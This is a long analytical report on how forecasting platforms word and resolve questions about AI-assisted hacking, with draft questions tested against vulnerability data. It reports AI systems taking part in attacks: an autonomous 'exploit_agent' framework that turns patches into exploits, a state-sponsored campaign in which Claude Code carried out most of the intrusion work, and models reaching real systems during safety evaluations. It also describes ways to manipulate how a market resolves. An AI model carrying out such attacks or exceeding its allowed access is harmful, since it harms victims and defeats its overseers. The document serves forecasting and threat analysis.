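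Google supports the second claim, that AI discovered the flaw, by pointing to the type of flaw. Language models are good at noticing when code contradicts its developer's intention, whereas traditional scanners look for crashes and other known patterns. But people find such mistakes too, so the type of flaw makes AI discovery plausible, not necessarily likely. Google gives the stylistic signs as examples and may have other evidence that it has not published.

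A chatbot's style in an exploit script is weaker evidence that AI found the flaw when more people use AI to write code. Suppose that criminals write 1,000 exploits and that AI found the flaw behind 100 of them. Of those 100 scripts, 80 have a chatbot's style. If 5 per cent of the other 900 also have it, that is 45 scripts, and AI found the flaw in 80 of the 125 scripts with that style, or 64 per cent. If the criminals who found flaws themselves instead let a chatbot write half of their 900 scripts, 450 of those would have the style, and the share would fall to 80 of 530, or 15 per cent.

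By 2026 the second situation was probably closer to the truth. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August. They found that fake AI-written proofs of concept had become common whenever a flaw attracted attention, and that AI-style write-ups were more common than AI-written exploits. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

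As with Lantern's labels, attackers can delete such notes or add them to code they wrote themselves. The made-up severity score is perhaps the best of Google's signs, since a person has little reason to rate a flaw they are keeping secret, but it is just as easy to fake.

### Better evidence than style

Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check proofs of concept. Prompt logs show directly what a person asked an AI to do, but only the company that runs the model has them. If attackers run a model on their own machines, any logs exist only there.

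In November, Google reported that investigators had found attackers' tools on a server the attackers had left exposed, including a system that Google calls exploit_agent. The system watches popular web software for patches, compares the code before and after each one, works out what the flaw was, writes an exploit and runs it without waiting for a person. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, notes that two months earlier Google had seen no fully autonomous attack of this kind.

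This is much stronger evidence than tidy comments, because investigators could see the connections to several language models and the instructions for using them. It is weaker evidence of who the hackers were. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google identified them as Russian speakers from comments in the code, which anyone could write, and named no group or state. Stolen data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server also held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords, so the published accounts do not establish how many victims were compromised by AI-written exploits.

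Investigators who look for AI use still find it in a minority of attacks. Rapid7 found AI use in 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). That figure is a minimum, because an attacker's use of AI often leaves no trace on the victim's machines.

### The lists as resolution sources

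Lists of exploited flaws are a better measure of what attackers do than any count of discoveries. Their main weakness is that they include each flaw only once, no matter how many groups use it or how many organisations they break into. The BeyondTrust flaw adds one to the total whether six groups use it or 60. If AI let criminals attack ten times as many victims through the same flaws, the count would not change.

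The count also depends on how well attacks are detected. Charrier and colleagues think their total of 14 zero-days in routers and similar devices in 2025 is too low, because most such devices can't run the software that detects intruders. They also suspect that browser attacks have become harder to observe because attackers are more careful. The count can therefore fall as attackers become more skilled.

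None of these lists reliably records whether attackers used AI. Garrity could match his list to VulnCheck's only because he was asking who had found each flaw, and knowing that doesn't show who wrote the exploit.

Unlike CISA, VulnCheck sells security products, and it issued the CVE identifiers for 34 of the 495 flaws on its half-year list. But it is unclear which way its commercial interest would bias its report, since VulnCheck argues there that people have overhyped the danger from AI.

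An outsider could add an entry to VulnCheck's list more easily than to CISA's. VulnCheck's list accepts flaws of any age, and tens of thousands of old flaws are not on it. Someone could send attack code for a few of them across the internet until a sensor detected it, though this would hardly change a total of 495. A question about Garrity's 14 cases would be easier to manipulate, because three more would raise the rate from 1.3 to 1.6 per cent.

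The lists also change for reasons unrelated to attackers. VulnCheck links a large increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to WordPress security companies issuing many more CVE identifiers. Zero Day Clock maintains that the wider issuing of identifiers raised the number of published flaws but not the number listed as exploited, whereas VulnCheck's explanation suggests that it raised both. Google warns that its zero-day totals may change when investigators discover old attacks. A question's author should therefore state whether flaws are dated by first use, publication or listing.

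### Attribution as a resolution source

Unlike the lists, Google's reports address whether attackers used AI. But each report describes a single case, which does not measure how often attackers use AI or how much it helps them. The criminals in the May report might have found the same flaw without AI a month later. Exploit_agent is better evidence of uplift because it does continuously what a person would have to do patch by patch, although nobody has compared it with a skilled team.

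An attribution also depends on the judgement of the company that makes it. Google sells AI models and protection against hackers, and it promotes Big Sleep as a defence in its May report. It has reasons to publicise AI attacks and to find that the attackers used another company's model. Other investigators could have checked its claim about the May exploit if it had published the code and named the product, but it did neither.

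An attacker could force a "yes" without attacking anyone, by leaving an AI-styled exploit where Google would find it. Requiring a confirmed victim would make that much harder, as would requiring two unrelated organisations to reach the same conclusion. But requiring two organisations to agree might also exclude genuine cases, because often only one company has the evidence.

Google updates its AI threat tracker roughly every quarter, but the milestones keep changing. In May it announced the first zero-day developed with AI, and in November the first attack without a person involved at any stage. Neither report sets a threshold for how much AI must contribute. A question based on these reports would need its own threshold, along with rules for how to treat a "high confidence" judgment, an exploit that nobody used and a product that nobody has named.

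## How forecasting platforms have worded and settled questions on AI hacking

Question writers have had to set the kind of thresholds that Google's reports lack. Some of these questions are on Manifold, a site where anyone can write a question and people bet on it with play money called mana. The price of a "yes" share is the forecast, so a price of 90 means a 90 per cent chance. The question's author normally decides the outcome and may also bet on it.

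### An AI that finds a flaw "autonomously"

Manifold's question *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability* runs until the end of 2026. Under the original rules, a CVE report had to credit an AI agent with finding a new flaw autonomously. The AI had to find the flaw by its own analysis, not just help a person find it. The flaw had to be in a real, deployed system, so contest puzzles and deliberately weak software did not count. Fuzzers qualified if AI reasoned in a new way about how to attack the software. Scanners without AI reasoning, tools that match known patterns and "AI coding assistants" did not qualify.

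The question's author, an account called Terminator2, put the chance at about 55 per cent and bought 15 mana of "yes" at 49 per cent. Its comment carries a robot symbol, so the account may be automated. It thought AI could nearly do the work already and saw credit as the main obstacle, saying the question was about "attribution norms more than capability". A trader asked whether a discovery would count if a person filed the report but clearly credited the agent. According to an AI-written summary of the author's position, which Manifold added on February 14, 2026, an agent would count if it had demonstrably done the core work, even if a person filed the report, and a blog post or paper describing its role would be enough evidence.

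The clarification changes how earlier finds would fare.

| Flaw | Original rule | After the clarification |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6965 in SQLite, 2025 | No, the record credits a person "with assistance from" Big Sleep | Doubtful, because analysts had clues |
| Flaws in Chrome's V8, autumn 2025 | Perhaps, since the release notes credit Big Sleep but don't mention autonomy | Probably |
| Twelve OpenSSL flaws, January 2026 | No, the credits name AISLE's employees | Yes, if the author accepts AISLE's account |

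The rules set no earliest date, so AI had probably already met the clarified rule when the clarification appeared. The author still has a lot of discretion. In the ActiveMQ case, Claude spotted the dangerous combination of features itself, but Sunkavally chose the program and filtered the results, so a strict reader could call Claude a coding assistant.

The price reached 90 per cent in April, with 17 traders and only 920 mana traded in total. By then dozens of CVE records mentioned Anthropic, so the remaining 10 per cent can't have been mainly doubt about what AI could do. Traders had to guess how the author would read "autonomously", and a buyer at 90 stood to gain only 11 per cent in play money by January. Anthropic's dashboard has since listed many more CVE records for Claude's finds, which makes a "no" unlikely under the clarified rule.

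### Thresholds that AI may already have passed

A question's author can specify how it settles if public AI already meets the threshold. In Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, listed the "High" risk thresholds from OpenAI's safety framework. These included finding and demonstrating valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, and carrying out an attack on such a target from a detailed plan. When a trader asked what would happen if public AI already met a threshold, Mowshowitz replied that the threshold would win. He also froze the definitions at their wording of December 19, 2023, so that later revisions to OpenAI's framework would not change the question.

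The outcome still depends on Mowshowitz, who will pick a winner once he is at least 90 per cent confident. Traders gave the two hacking thresholds 15 and 4 per cent chances of being reached first, which does not show how likely they thought each was to be reached at all. Another threshold may have won already, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records that OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rose to High in 2025.

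### Words that traders could read in different ways

Question writers tend to define the damage from an attack more carefully than AI's part in it. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) covered attacks before 2025 that used large language models "in some important way". Credible sources had to report that the attack caused a death, caused at least $10 million in damage, or made a medical facility, government facility or company worth at least $100 million lose its basic functions. Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* copied these criteria. A Manifold trader asked whether a mass of phishing emails written by a language model would count, which the criteria do not settle.

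The question resolved negatively on both sites. Metaculus shows a forecast of 0.4 per cent from 129 people, but forecasts fall towards zero as a deadline approaches and the event has not happened. Metaculus also ran a version that allowed bots and had a deadline of September 30, 2024. Its 32 forecasters gave 35 per cent, and it also resolved negatively.

A real campaign shows how much the wording of a forecasting question matters. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. The model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, according to State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident*, though only some of the break-ins succeeded. State of AI had predicted an AI-driven attack that would cause an emergency debate at NATO or the United Nations. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack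 in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) required generative AI to play an "important causal role", and its three forecasters put the probability at 19 per cent. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required disruption to critical infrastructure.

| Wording, ignoring its deadline | Would the campaign have counted? |
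|---|---|
| "Important causal role" in a "large-scale" attack (Metaculus) | Arguably, if 30 targets is large-scale |
| Death, shutdown or $10 million in damage (Metaculus) | Not on what Anthropic disclosed |
| Disruption to infrastructure (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | No, because it excluded pure espionage |
| Emergency NATO or UN debate (State of AI) | No, because neither body held one |

Even "major cyberattack" has no shared definition. Accrue's *Will the US conduct a cyberattack on Iran by March 31* counted significant unauthorised access to core national systems, which would include some of the spying that RAND excluded.

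A question about whether an AI acted "autonomously" is easier to settle when its author specifies what type of incident counts and what type of document can show it. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* covers a deployed AI system that gets into such systems without anyone directly intending a major breach, and an official report is one way to document the incident. But "deployed" could exclude some of the summer 2026 cases in which models reached real systems during safety evaluations, because some of those models were still in testing.

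Manifold's market *a system with comparable cyber capabilities to Mythos will be widely available* (2026) resolves according to "relevant experts, technical benchmarks, or industry consensus", which may disagree. GPT-6 Astra far outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, but the UK's tests of Astra used a version without the public version's safeguards. Whoever resolves the market would have to decide whether a skill counts as widely available if the public model refuses to use it. The market's probability was 90 per cent.

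A clearly defined question can also measure the wrong thing. Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet real money, ran questions on the release of Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The rules, as reproduced by ClearMarket, required Anthropic to release "A model called Mythos". Stokastic's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1, a generally available model of the same tier, settled a question about the next "Mythos-class" model but not the one about a public Mythos. Mythos 5.1 settled neither, because Anthropic offered it by invitation only. Someone who correctly forecast when the public would get such a model could therefore have lost money because of its name.

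### Facts that nobody had to publish

Manifold's *Will GPT-5.3-Codex (or successor) independently fix a critical security vulnerability* (2026) had a deadline of July 1, 2026. The model had to find a flaw in its own code or training infrastructure, then write, install and check the fix, all without human involvement. The question would resolve "no" without evidence from OpenAI or credible technical documents. But OpenAI has no duty to announce flaws in its own systems or say who checked the repair. The price of 10 per cent therefore combines the chance of the event with the chance that OpenAI would describe it. An AI wrote the question's description.

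Other questions relied on general opinion. *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed* (Metaculus, 2023) and *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) both required an event that people "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave each a probability of about 1 per cent, and both resolved negatively. The thresholds were so high that nobody had to decide what "widely" meant, but someone would have had to if one security company had blamed a theft on AI and another had not.

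Developers' own risk ratings look like a better source because companies publish them, but someone still has to record the answer to each question. In a survey run by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, the median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from Low to Medium during 2025, which it did. Metaculus hosted the same question for several groups. One version, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, had eight forecasters and resolved positively. Metaculus still showed an identical question from a Harvard student group as open, at 90 per cent, after the deadline, although nobody disputed the outcome.

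The survey had a similar question about persuasion, meaning AI's ability to change people's minds. Forecasters gave a 40 per cent chance that the rating would rise to High, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and the organisers voided the question. They could still have settled it if it had used Mowshowitz's frozen definitions.

A rating can also rise because a company becomes more cautious. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI defines High as the ability to build working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It also says it is planning as though each new model could reach that level. Forecasters answering a question about the rating are therefore predicting OpenAI's decision, which may come before firm evidence that a model has the ability.

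### Rules changed midway, and authors who bet

In Manifold's *How many Code Vulnerabilities (Published CVE Records) will there be in 2025*, a change of title nearly reversed the answer. The author, MrBeastly, originally asked how much the number of published CVE records would *increase* that year. The source was clearly the count on CVE.org, which stood at 40,077 for 2024, but the answer options were unclear. The option labelled "50%" covered anything below 20,038. The next, "100%", ran from 40,077 to 80,158, and no named option covered the gap.

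MrBeastly said "100%" meant the same total as in 2024. Traders replied that a 100 per cent increase would mean a total of about 80,000. MrBeastly later changed the title to ask "how many" records there would be. Under that title, "100%" would win with a total of 48,000, an increase of only 8,000. The traders said MrBeastly had been buying that option. They asked Manifold's moderators to step in, and one moderator at first thought the two titles meant the same thing.

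CVE.org's final total was 48,244, up 8,167, or about 20 per cent. The question settled on January 30, 2026, under the original wording, so "50%" won. Traders had that option at 71 per cent and "100%" at 22 per cent. The options were so wide that Epoch AI's and FIRST's slightly different totals for the year would have given the same answer.

The creator of the question on autonomous discovery had the same conflict of interest. The same account wrote the rules, bet on "yes", relaxed the credit requirement, which favoured "yes", and would decide the outcome. The bet was tiny, since Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, and the clarification was sensible because CVE records need not name the finder's tools. But the same change would have looked much worse with a larger bet.

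On exchanges that use real money, someone other than the question's author decides the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that a staff member at Kalshi decides whether the event meets the criteria. Polymarket instead holds a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and those on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. This rewards people for voting as they expect others to vote. The obvious choice is usually the true answer, but the system works less well when the rules are unclear and no answer is obvious.

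A question about cyberattacks "in 2027" needs to say from the start whether the date of the attack or the date of its confirmation counts, because victims often confirm attacks weeks or months after they happen. A dispute over a Polymarket question about whether MicroStrategy would sell bitcoin shows the risk. On June 1 the company disclosed that it had sold some in the last days of May, and the price of "yes" jumped to 81 per cent, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. Polymarket then posted a clarification that the date of confirmation counted, not the date of the sale, and the price fell almost to zero.

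Undefined words can also cause disputes when real money is at stake. Traders put more than $47 million into Kalshi's question about who would perform at the Super Bowl. According to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, people disputed whether the rapper Cardi B had performed after she danced and mouthed lyrics during another singer's show. Whether an AI acted "autonomously" would be at least as hard to judge.

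### Questions that settled without trouble

RAND's question on AI-enabled state attacks had the most thorough rules. It opened on December 19, 2025, and an attack had to meet three conditions before July 1, 2026:

1. It used AI substantially, for example to find flaws, write phishing messages or steal data. Credible reporting that called it "AI-enabled", or something similar, was enough.
2. A government of a G20 country, an established security company or a similar body attributed it to a state or to a group with known state ties.
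3. It measurably disrupted critical infrastructure in one of 19 named countries, for example through an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million.

Blocked attacks, pure espionage and shutdowns that defenders ordered as a precaution did not count. The 67 forecasters' final probability was 4 per cent, and the question resolved No on the day it closed.

The rules specified which sources would count and how to settle most awkward cases, but they were less clear about what counted as using AI. RAND's background note cites a survey in which half of respondents at infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. If AI-written phishing was enough, many state attacks would have met the first condition, so the 4 per cent mainly reflected doubt that a state would cause serious disruption and be publicly blamed for it within six months. An attack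 in June that investigators attributed in August would not have counted.

Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025* had a more exact test of AI's role. A "yes" required AI software to spread along a chain of three computers, breaking into each and installing itself on the next against the owner's will. The AI had to write code, run commands and control the malware's tools, which excluded a simple virus that copied an AI program. The one loose clause allowed a "yes" without a directly observed chain if there was "overwhelming evidence" of one. The question had 108 traders and resolved "no".

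The closest example for hacking contests is Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025*, about a benchmark of 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag events. The question named AI Digest as its source and allowed extra tools and software as long as the AI had no systematic unfair advantage over people. The best score was 35 per cent when AI Digest's survey opened. The median forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters wrongly expected AI companies to hide high scores to avoid scrutiny. Eighty-two per cent of 40 tasks is 32.8, so the result was probably rounded or averaged. This made no difference on Manifold, where one option covered 75 to 85 per cent.

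Annual official reports are another dependable source for settling questions. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the total monetary value of victim losses* (2019) stopped taking forecasts at the end of 2019 and was settled using the FBI's internet crime report, due the following spring. The answer was between $3.5 billion and $4.5 billion. The question allowed for the delay between an event and the report on it, which the MicroStrategy question's rules had left unclear.

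The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used the same FBI series to ask a panel about AI. The median expert expected reported losses in 2031 of $46 billion if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion, or 52 per cent more, if it progressed rapidly. The difference is closer to a forecast of attacker uplift than most questions provide, but nobody can settle it, because at most one of the two futures will happen. Much of the loss also comes from fraud that involves no software flaw.

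Losses reported to the FBI rose from about $2.7 billion in 2018 to $10.3 billion in 2022, roughly 40 per cent a year, before most criminals had a capable chatbot. They then rose about 27 per cent a year, to nearly $21 billion in 2025. A question on whether losses would keep growing would probably resolve positively, but that would be poor evidence that AI was the cause.

The institute also explained publicly why an event that nearly met the criterion for one of its questions did not count. It had asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because the models were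 already out. It kept to the question's wording, though that may have been narrower than what people cared about.

A question with clear rules can still be badly forecast. Manifold's *Will code vulnerabilities (CVE records) more then double in 2025* used CVE.org's count and avoided the confusion of its sister question, yet its probability was still 41 per cent in November 2025. Epoch AI counted about 39,400 new records by the end of October, an average of about 3,900 a month. Doubling the 2024 total would have taken over 40,000 more in the last two months of the year. Only six people had traded on the question, and apparently none had bet enough to correct the probability.

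## Four draft questions tested against past data

Question writers can find many faults in a draft by testing it on past years. Each of the next four drafts could have opened on July 1, 2025, and again with new dates on July 1, 2026.

### A yearly total of CVE records

> Will more than 48,000 CVE records appear in 2025? The count covers records listed with a 2025 publication date in the CVE Program's public files. The question closes on December 31, 2025 and settles on January 15, 2026. If the files disappear, the count will use the US National Vulnerability Database instead.

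The threshold is based on the rate at the time. Cisco Talos (2025), Cisco's security research group, counted an average of 131 new records a day in the first half of 2025, which would come to 47,815 over a full year.

Someone settling this question from CVE.org in January 2026 would have found 48,244 records and answered yes. Epoch AI now counts 47,801 from the CVE programme's files, which would make the answer no. Records that authorities have since withdrawn may explain some of the gap.

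The same method would have set the 2026 threshold at about 70,000, because 34,903 records appeared in the first 181 days. Epoch's running total passed that threshold in late September, so the second version resolves yes.

The 2025 answer is not evidence about attackers, since it depends on which of two nearly equal totals was used to settle the question. The 2026 answer reflects a real surge in published flaws, but in the first half of the year attackers started using new flaws no faster than before. The number of records published annually also rose by 40 per cent in 2024, when Linux began assigning vulnerability numbers to thousands of its bug fixes, and by only 20 per cent in 2025. A change in how one project records its bugs can therefore be mistaken for a change in hacking.

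### Half of OpenSSL's flaws

> Will OpenSSL credit AI systems with finding the vulnerabilities in at least half of the CVE records it publishes from July 1 to December 31, 2025? The question settles on January 15, 2026, based on the "Found by" lines in OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities, or on its security advisories if the list is no longer available.

The credits in OpenSSL's list for version 3.5 give very different answers depending on what counts as an AI system.

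| Period | Flaws | Credits that name AISLE, Anthropic or AntAISecurityLab | Credits that name an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 3 | 3 (100%) | 0 |
| January–June 2026 | 34 | 24 (71%) | 1 (3%) |
| July 1–November 17, 2026 | 31 | 2 (6%) | 0 |

If the credit has to name a model, the answer is no every time. Only one credit in the table does so, for a high-severity flaw from June 2026 that OpenSSL credits to Thai Duong of "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". If the credit only has to name a company known for finding flaws with AI, the 2025 question resolves positively. The 2026 question would almost certainly resolve negatively, because those companies would need 27 more flaws by December 31, with no new ones from anyone else.

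On the looser reading of the question, AI's share fell from 100 to 6 per cent while the models became much better at finding flaws, the ability the question was meant to track.

The share also depends on how shared credits are counted. Five of the 24 flaws in the middle row are also credited to finders with no stated link to AISLE or Anthropic, and one of those five has eight people credited. Excluding all five would lower the share to 56 per cent. It also matters whether CVEs are dated by assignment or publication. AISLE's claim to 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs "assigned in 2025", which Schneier quotes, includes ten that OpenSSL published in January 2026.

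Finders and maintainers also know about some flaws months before publication. According to OpenSSL's advisory for one flaw, published on September 29, 2026, a finder first reported it on May 2. Anyone betting in July was competing with people who already knew about some of the flaws to be published that autumn.

### Flaws that attackers use within a month

> Will attackers exploit more than 220 of the flaws published from July 1 to December 31, 2025 within 31 days of each flaw's publication? The question resolves on March 1, 2026, using VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, or CISA's list if VulnCheck's is no longer available.

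The threshold is about an eighth above VulnCheck's figure of 196 for 2024. VulnCheck gives 194 for 2025 without saying whether that covers six months or twelve. It can't cover the full year, because the company listed about 880 flaws in 2025 and 28.9 per cent of them, roughly 255, already had evidence of attacks by the day of publication. If 194 is a typical half-year, the answer to the 2025 question is no.

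The 2026 version of the question has no answer yet, because a flaw published on December 31 could still qualify until January 31, 2027, and evidence of attacks often takes longer to surface. VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws for the first half of 2026, which would also have made the answer no. Google's counts to August rose faster, so the second half could turn out differently.

This draft comes closest to measuring what attackers do, but its fallback is CISA's list, which is so much shorter than VulnCheck's that switching to it would almost guarantee the question resolves no. The draft also leaves unclear whether the 31 days end when someone first sees an attack or when VulnCheck lists the flaw.

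### An AI-built zero-day, according to Google

> Will Google's threat intelligence group state with high confidence, between July 1, 2025 and June 30, 2026, that AI built a zero-day exploit used in an attack? The question resolves on July 15, 2026, based on the group's published reports. If the group stops publishing, reports from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre will be used instead.

The first report in that period, from November 2025, would not have been enough for a yes. In it, Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running, but no AI-built zero-day. The May 2026 report came much closer, and people could reasonably have answered the question yes or no.

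Google had described the attacker both as "using" the exploit and as planning to use it, and press accounts differed too. HotHardware's title, *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, supports a yes, but The Next Web reported that Google found the flaw before the criminals deployed the exploit, which supports a no.

The word "built" is also a problem. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model "to support the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw, so a strict settler could answer no even if a victim came forward.

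The version that opened in July 2026 has had no qualifying report so far. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation, but this describes a trend, so it does not qualify. Exploit_agent, the system in the November report, built its exploits from patches, so the flaws were n-days and do not count. Someone settling the question quickly might still be misled by the headline of Arghire (2026), *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*.

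The question could therefore have resolved yes in the first year because of an exploit that may never have reached a victim, and it would resolve no in the second even though Google found a system that was running attacks by itself.

### The cost of forcing an answer

Suppose a trader holds *n* "yes" shares that each pay $1 and cost *p*. Forcing a yes is profitable if it costs less than

*n* × (1 − *p*)

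For 10,000 shares bought at 20 cents, the limit is $8,000. A company seeking publicity might pay more because it would also benefit from the headline.

The estimates below assume that skilled work costs $100 an hour. They also assume that an authority needs 15 minutes to assign a number to an old advisory and two hours for a flaw that attackers already use, and that an outsider needs two hours to find and report an easy new flaw and a week for one in OpenSSL. The one-week figure is based on a Trail of Bits engineer's week of work on curl, which led to one confirmed vulnerability. Any of these figures could be several times too high or too low.

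| Question | What a yes still needs | Cost to an insider | Cost to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records in 2025, by Epoch's count | 200 records | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| OpenSSL, second half of 2026 | 14 changed credits, or 27 new flaws | A few emails | About $110,000 |
| Quick exploitation, second half of 2025 | 27 listed flaws | About $5,000 | Perhaps a few thousand dollars, and a crime |
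| Google's statement | One sentence | Almost nothing | Hundreds of dollars, with uncertain success |

The insider in the first row is a numbering authority with a backlog, which could publish 200 old but genuine advisories in a day. Forcing a "no" answer in 2026 would have been practically impossible, because authorities would have had to hold back more than 36,000 of the records they had published by the end of November.

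The OpenSSL draft question is the easiest for finders to influence, since they lose nothing by asking for an AI credit. Suppose Trail of Bits and the independent researcher Bhabani Sankar Das asked OpenSSL to name an AI tool in all their credits since July 2026. The looser count would rise from two to 15 of the 31 flaws, one short of the 16 needed to reach half. The list doesn't show whether they used AI, and the request could be honest. An AI company looking for publicity could also offer its tool free to OpenSSL's regular finders in return for a mention.

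The data provider could unintentionally change the answer to the third draft question. Garrity (2025), in *State of Exploitation*, reports that VulnCheck issued at least 32 CVE identifiers for flaws that attackers were already using, after a June 2025 audit of data from Shadowserver, an organisation that monitors attacks on the internet. Each flaw counts as exploited by the day of publication, however long the attacks had been going on. A similar audit that autumn would have raised the count from 194 to at least 226 and changed the answer to yes. VulnCheck had also just added the security company CrowdSec as a source, which contributed significantly to its total.

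An outsider could send attack code for newly published flaws across the internet until sensors detected it. Doing this is a crime in most countries, and two dozen entries from one source might look suspicious.

Someone could try to influence the outcome of the fourth draft question by using AI to find a flaw in an obscure web tool, writing an exploit in a chatbot's style and leaving it on an exposed server. They could supply a "victim" by attacking a company they own. Google would still have to find the exploit, believe it was genuine and publish before the deadline. Google could also settle the question by writing "used" instead of "planned to use".

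### Repairing the drafts

All four questions should be settled from a copy of the source that the author saves at a stated hour and time zone. The author should publish the copy's hash so that nobody can later dispute its contents. The time zone matters because Anthropic changed its ledger's dates from Pacific Time to UTC after August 2026, which moved some of them forward by a day.

Changes made after the saved copy should not count, even if they correct a mistake. Otherwise, a settled question could be reopened when a publisher lowers its total, as Anthropic did in November. Setting the date several months after the period ends would catch most corrections, but forecasters would have to wait longer. A named person or body with no stake in the answer should settle disputes.

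The CVE question works better without a threshold.

> How many CVE records will carry a publication date in 2027 (UTC)? Forecasters give one number for the 21 software makers and projects that Epoch AI tracks separately and another for all other authorities. The counts will come from a copy of the CVE Program's files as of noon UTC on February 1, 2028, or from the last monthly copy if those files are gone. Epoch AI settles disputes about how to count.

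If a platform scores forecasts by their distance from the result, 200 extra records out of 48,000 hardly matter. A rise only among the other authorities would suggest that GitHub or VulnCheck was clearing old cases, while a rise in both groups would suggest that people were finding more flaws. Neither number is evidence of who found the flaws or whether an attacker could use them.

The OpenSSL question needs evidence that the credits don't contain.

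> Will AI be the first to identify at least half of the flaws that OpenSSL publishes in 2027? By March 1, 2028, the author will ask every credited finder whether an AI system pointed out the flaw before a person did. The answer is yes if confirmed AI finds make up at least half of the flaws, and no if they would make up less than half even with every unanswered case counted as an AI find. Otherwise the question is void. If OpenSSL's list is no longer available, the author will use a copy saved after its last release. A named maintainer from another project will settle disputes.

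This rule treats silence about AI use as missing information rather than as human work. From credits alone, AI's share in the second half of 2026 could be anywhere from 6 to 100 per cent, so the question would be void. The survey would take far longer than the 15 minutes that Metaculus allows its staff, so the question's author would have to run it and publish the replies. Running the same survey at curl would show whether a change was specific to OpenSSL. Finders could still lie, and most of the flaws would probably be of little use to attackers. OpenSSL rated only three of the 65 flaws in the table's two 2026 rows as high severity and none as critical.

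For quick exploitation, old flaws make a useful comparison group. Better detection should reveal more attacks on both old and new flaws, while faster attackers should mainly affect the new ones. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 include about 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days and 148 that were more than a year old when evidence of their use appeared. The ratio is

200 / 148 = 1.35

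If new sensors raised both counts by 15 per cent, the ratio would stay at 1.35, but if only the first count rose by 15 per cent, it would be 1.55.

> Will the ratio of quickly exploited flaws to old exploited flaws exceed 1.6 for January to June 2027? Quickly exploited flaws have evidence of attacks within 31 days of publication, and old exploited flaws have their first such evidence more than a year after publication. Flaws that VulnCheck itself numbered do not count. The question resolves using a copy of VulnCheck's list from noon UTC on October 1, 2027, or the last monthly copy if the list is gone. A named analyst at another company settles disputes.

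The choice of 1.6 should depend on how much the ratio moved in earlier half-years. Excluding VulnCheck's own identifiers keeps another Shadowserver audit from affecting the ratio, though it also drops some genuine cases. The ratio still cannot show how many organisations attackers broke into or whether AI helped them. It could also miss attackers' progress if AI made them quicker at exploiting old flaws as well as new ones.

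The Google question needs definitions for three of its words.

> Will Google's threat intelligence group report in 2027 that attackers broke into an organisation using an AI-written exploit for a flaw that had no patch at the time? The report must express high confidence that AI wrote the exploit and must name the flaw. A body unconnected with Google must also confirm the break-in. The answer will be based on copies of both reports from January 31, 2028. If Google has stopped publishing, reports from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre will be used instead. A named investigator outside the AI industry will settle disputes.

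The May 2026 exploit would clearly have failed this test, because Google named neither the product nor a victim. A second question, worded the same way but about flaws that already had patches, could cover cases like exploit_agent. The repaired version would miss attacks whose victims stay silent. A single case would be enough for a yes, which could not show how common such attacks were or whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI.

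### Pairing discovery with exploitation

Much of the confusion in these drafts comes from using one number to measure two things. One question can ask whether the number of CVE records will grow by more than 25 per cent over the previous half-year, and another can ask the same about quickly exploited flaws.

| Records | Quickly exploited flaws | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No sign of change in either |
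| Yes | No | People are finding or publishing more, and attackers aren't using more |
| No | Yes | Attackers are faster, or defenders notice more attacks |
| Yes | Yes | Attackers are faster, or simply have more flaws to choose from |

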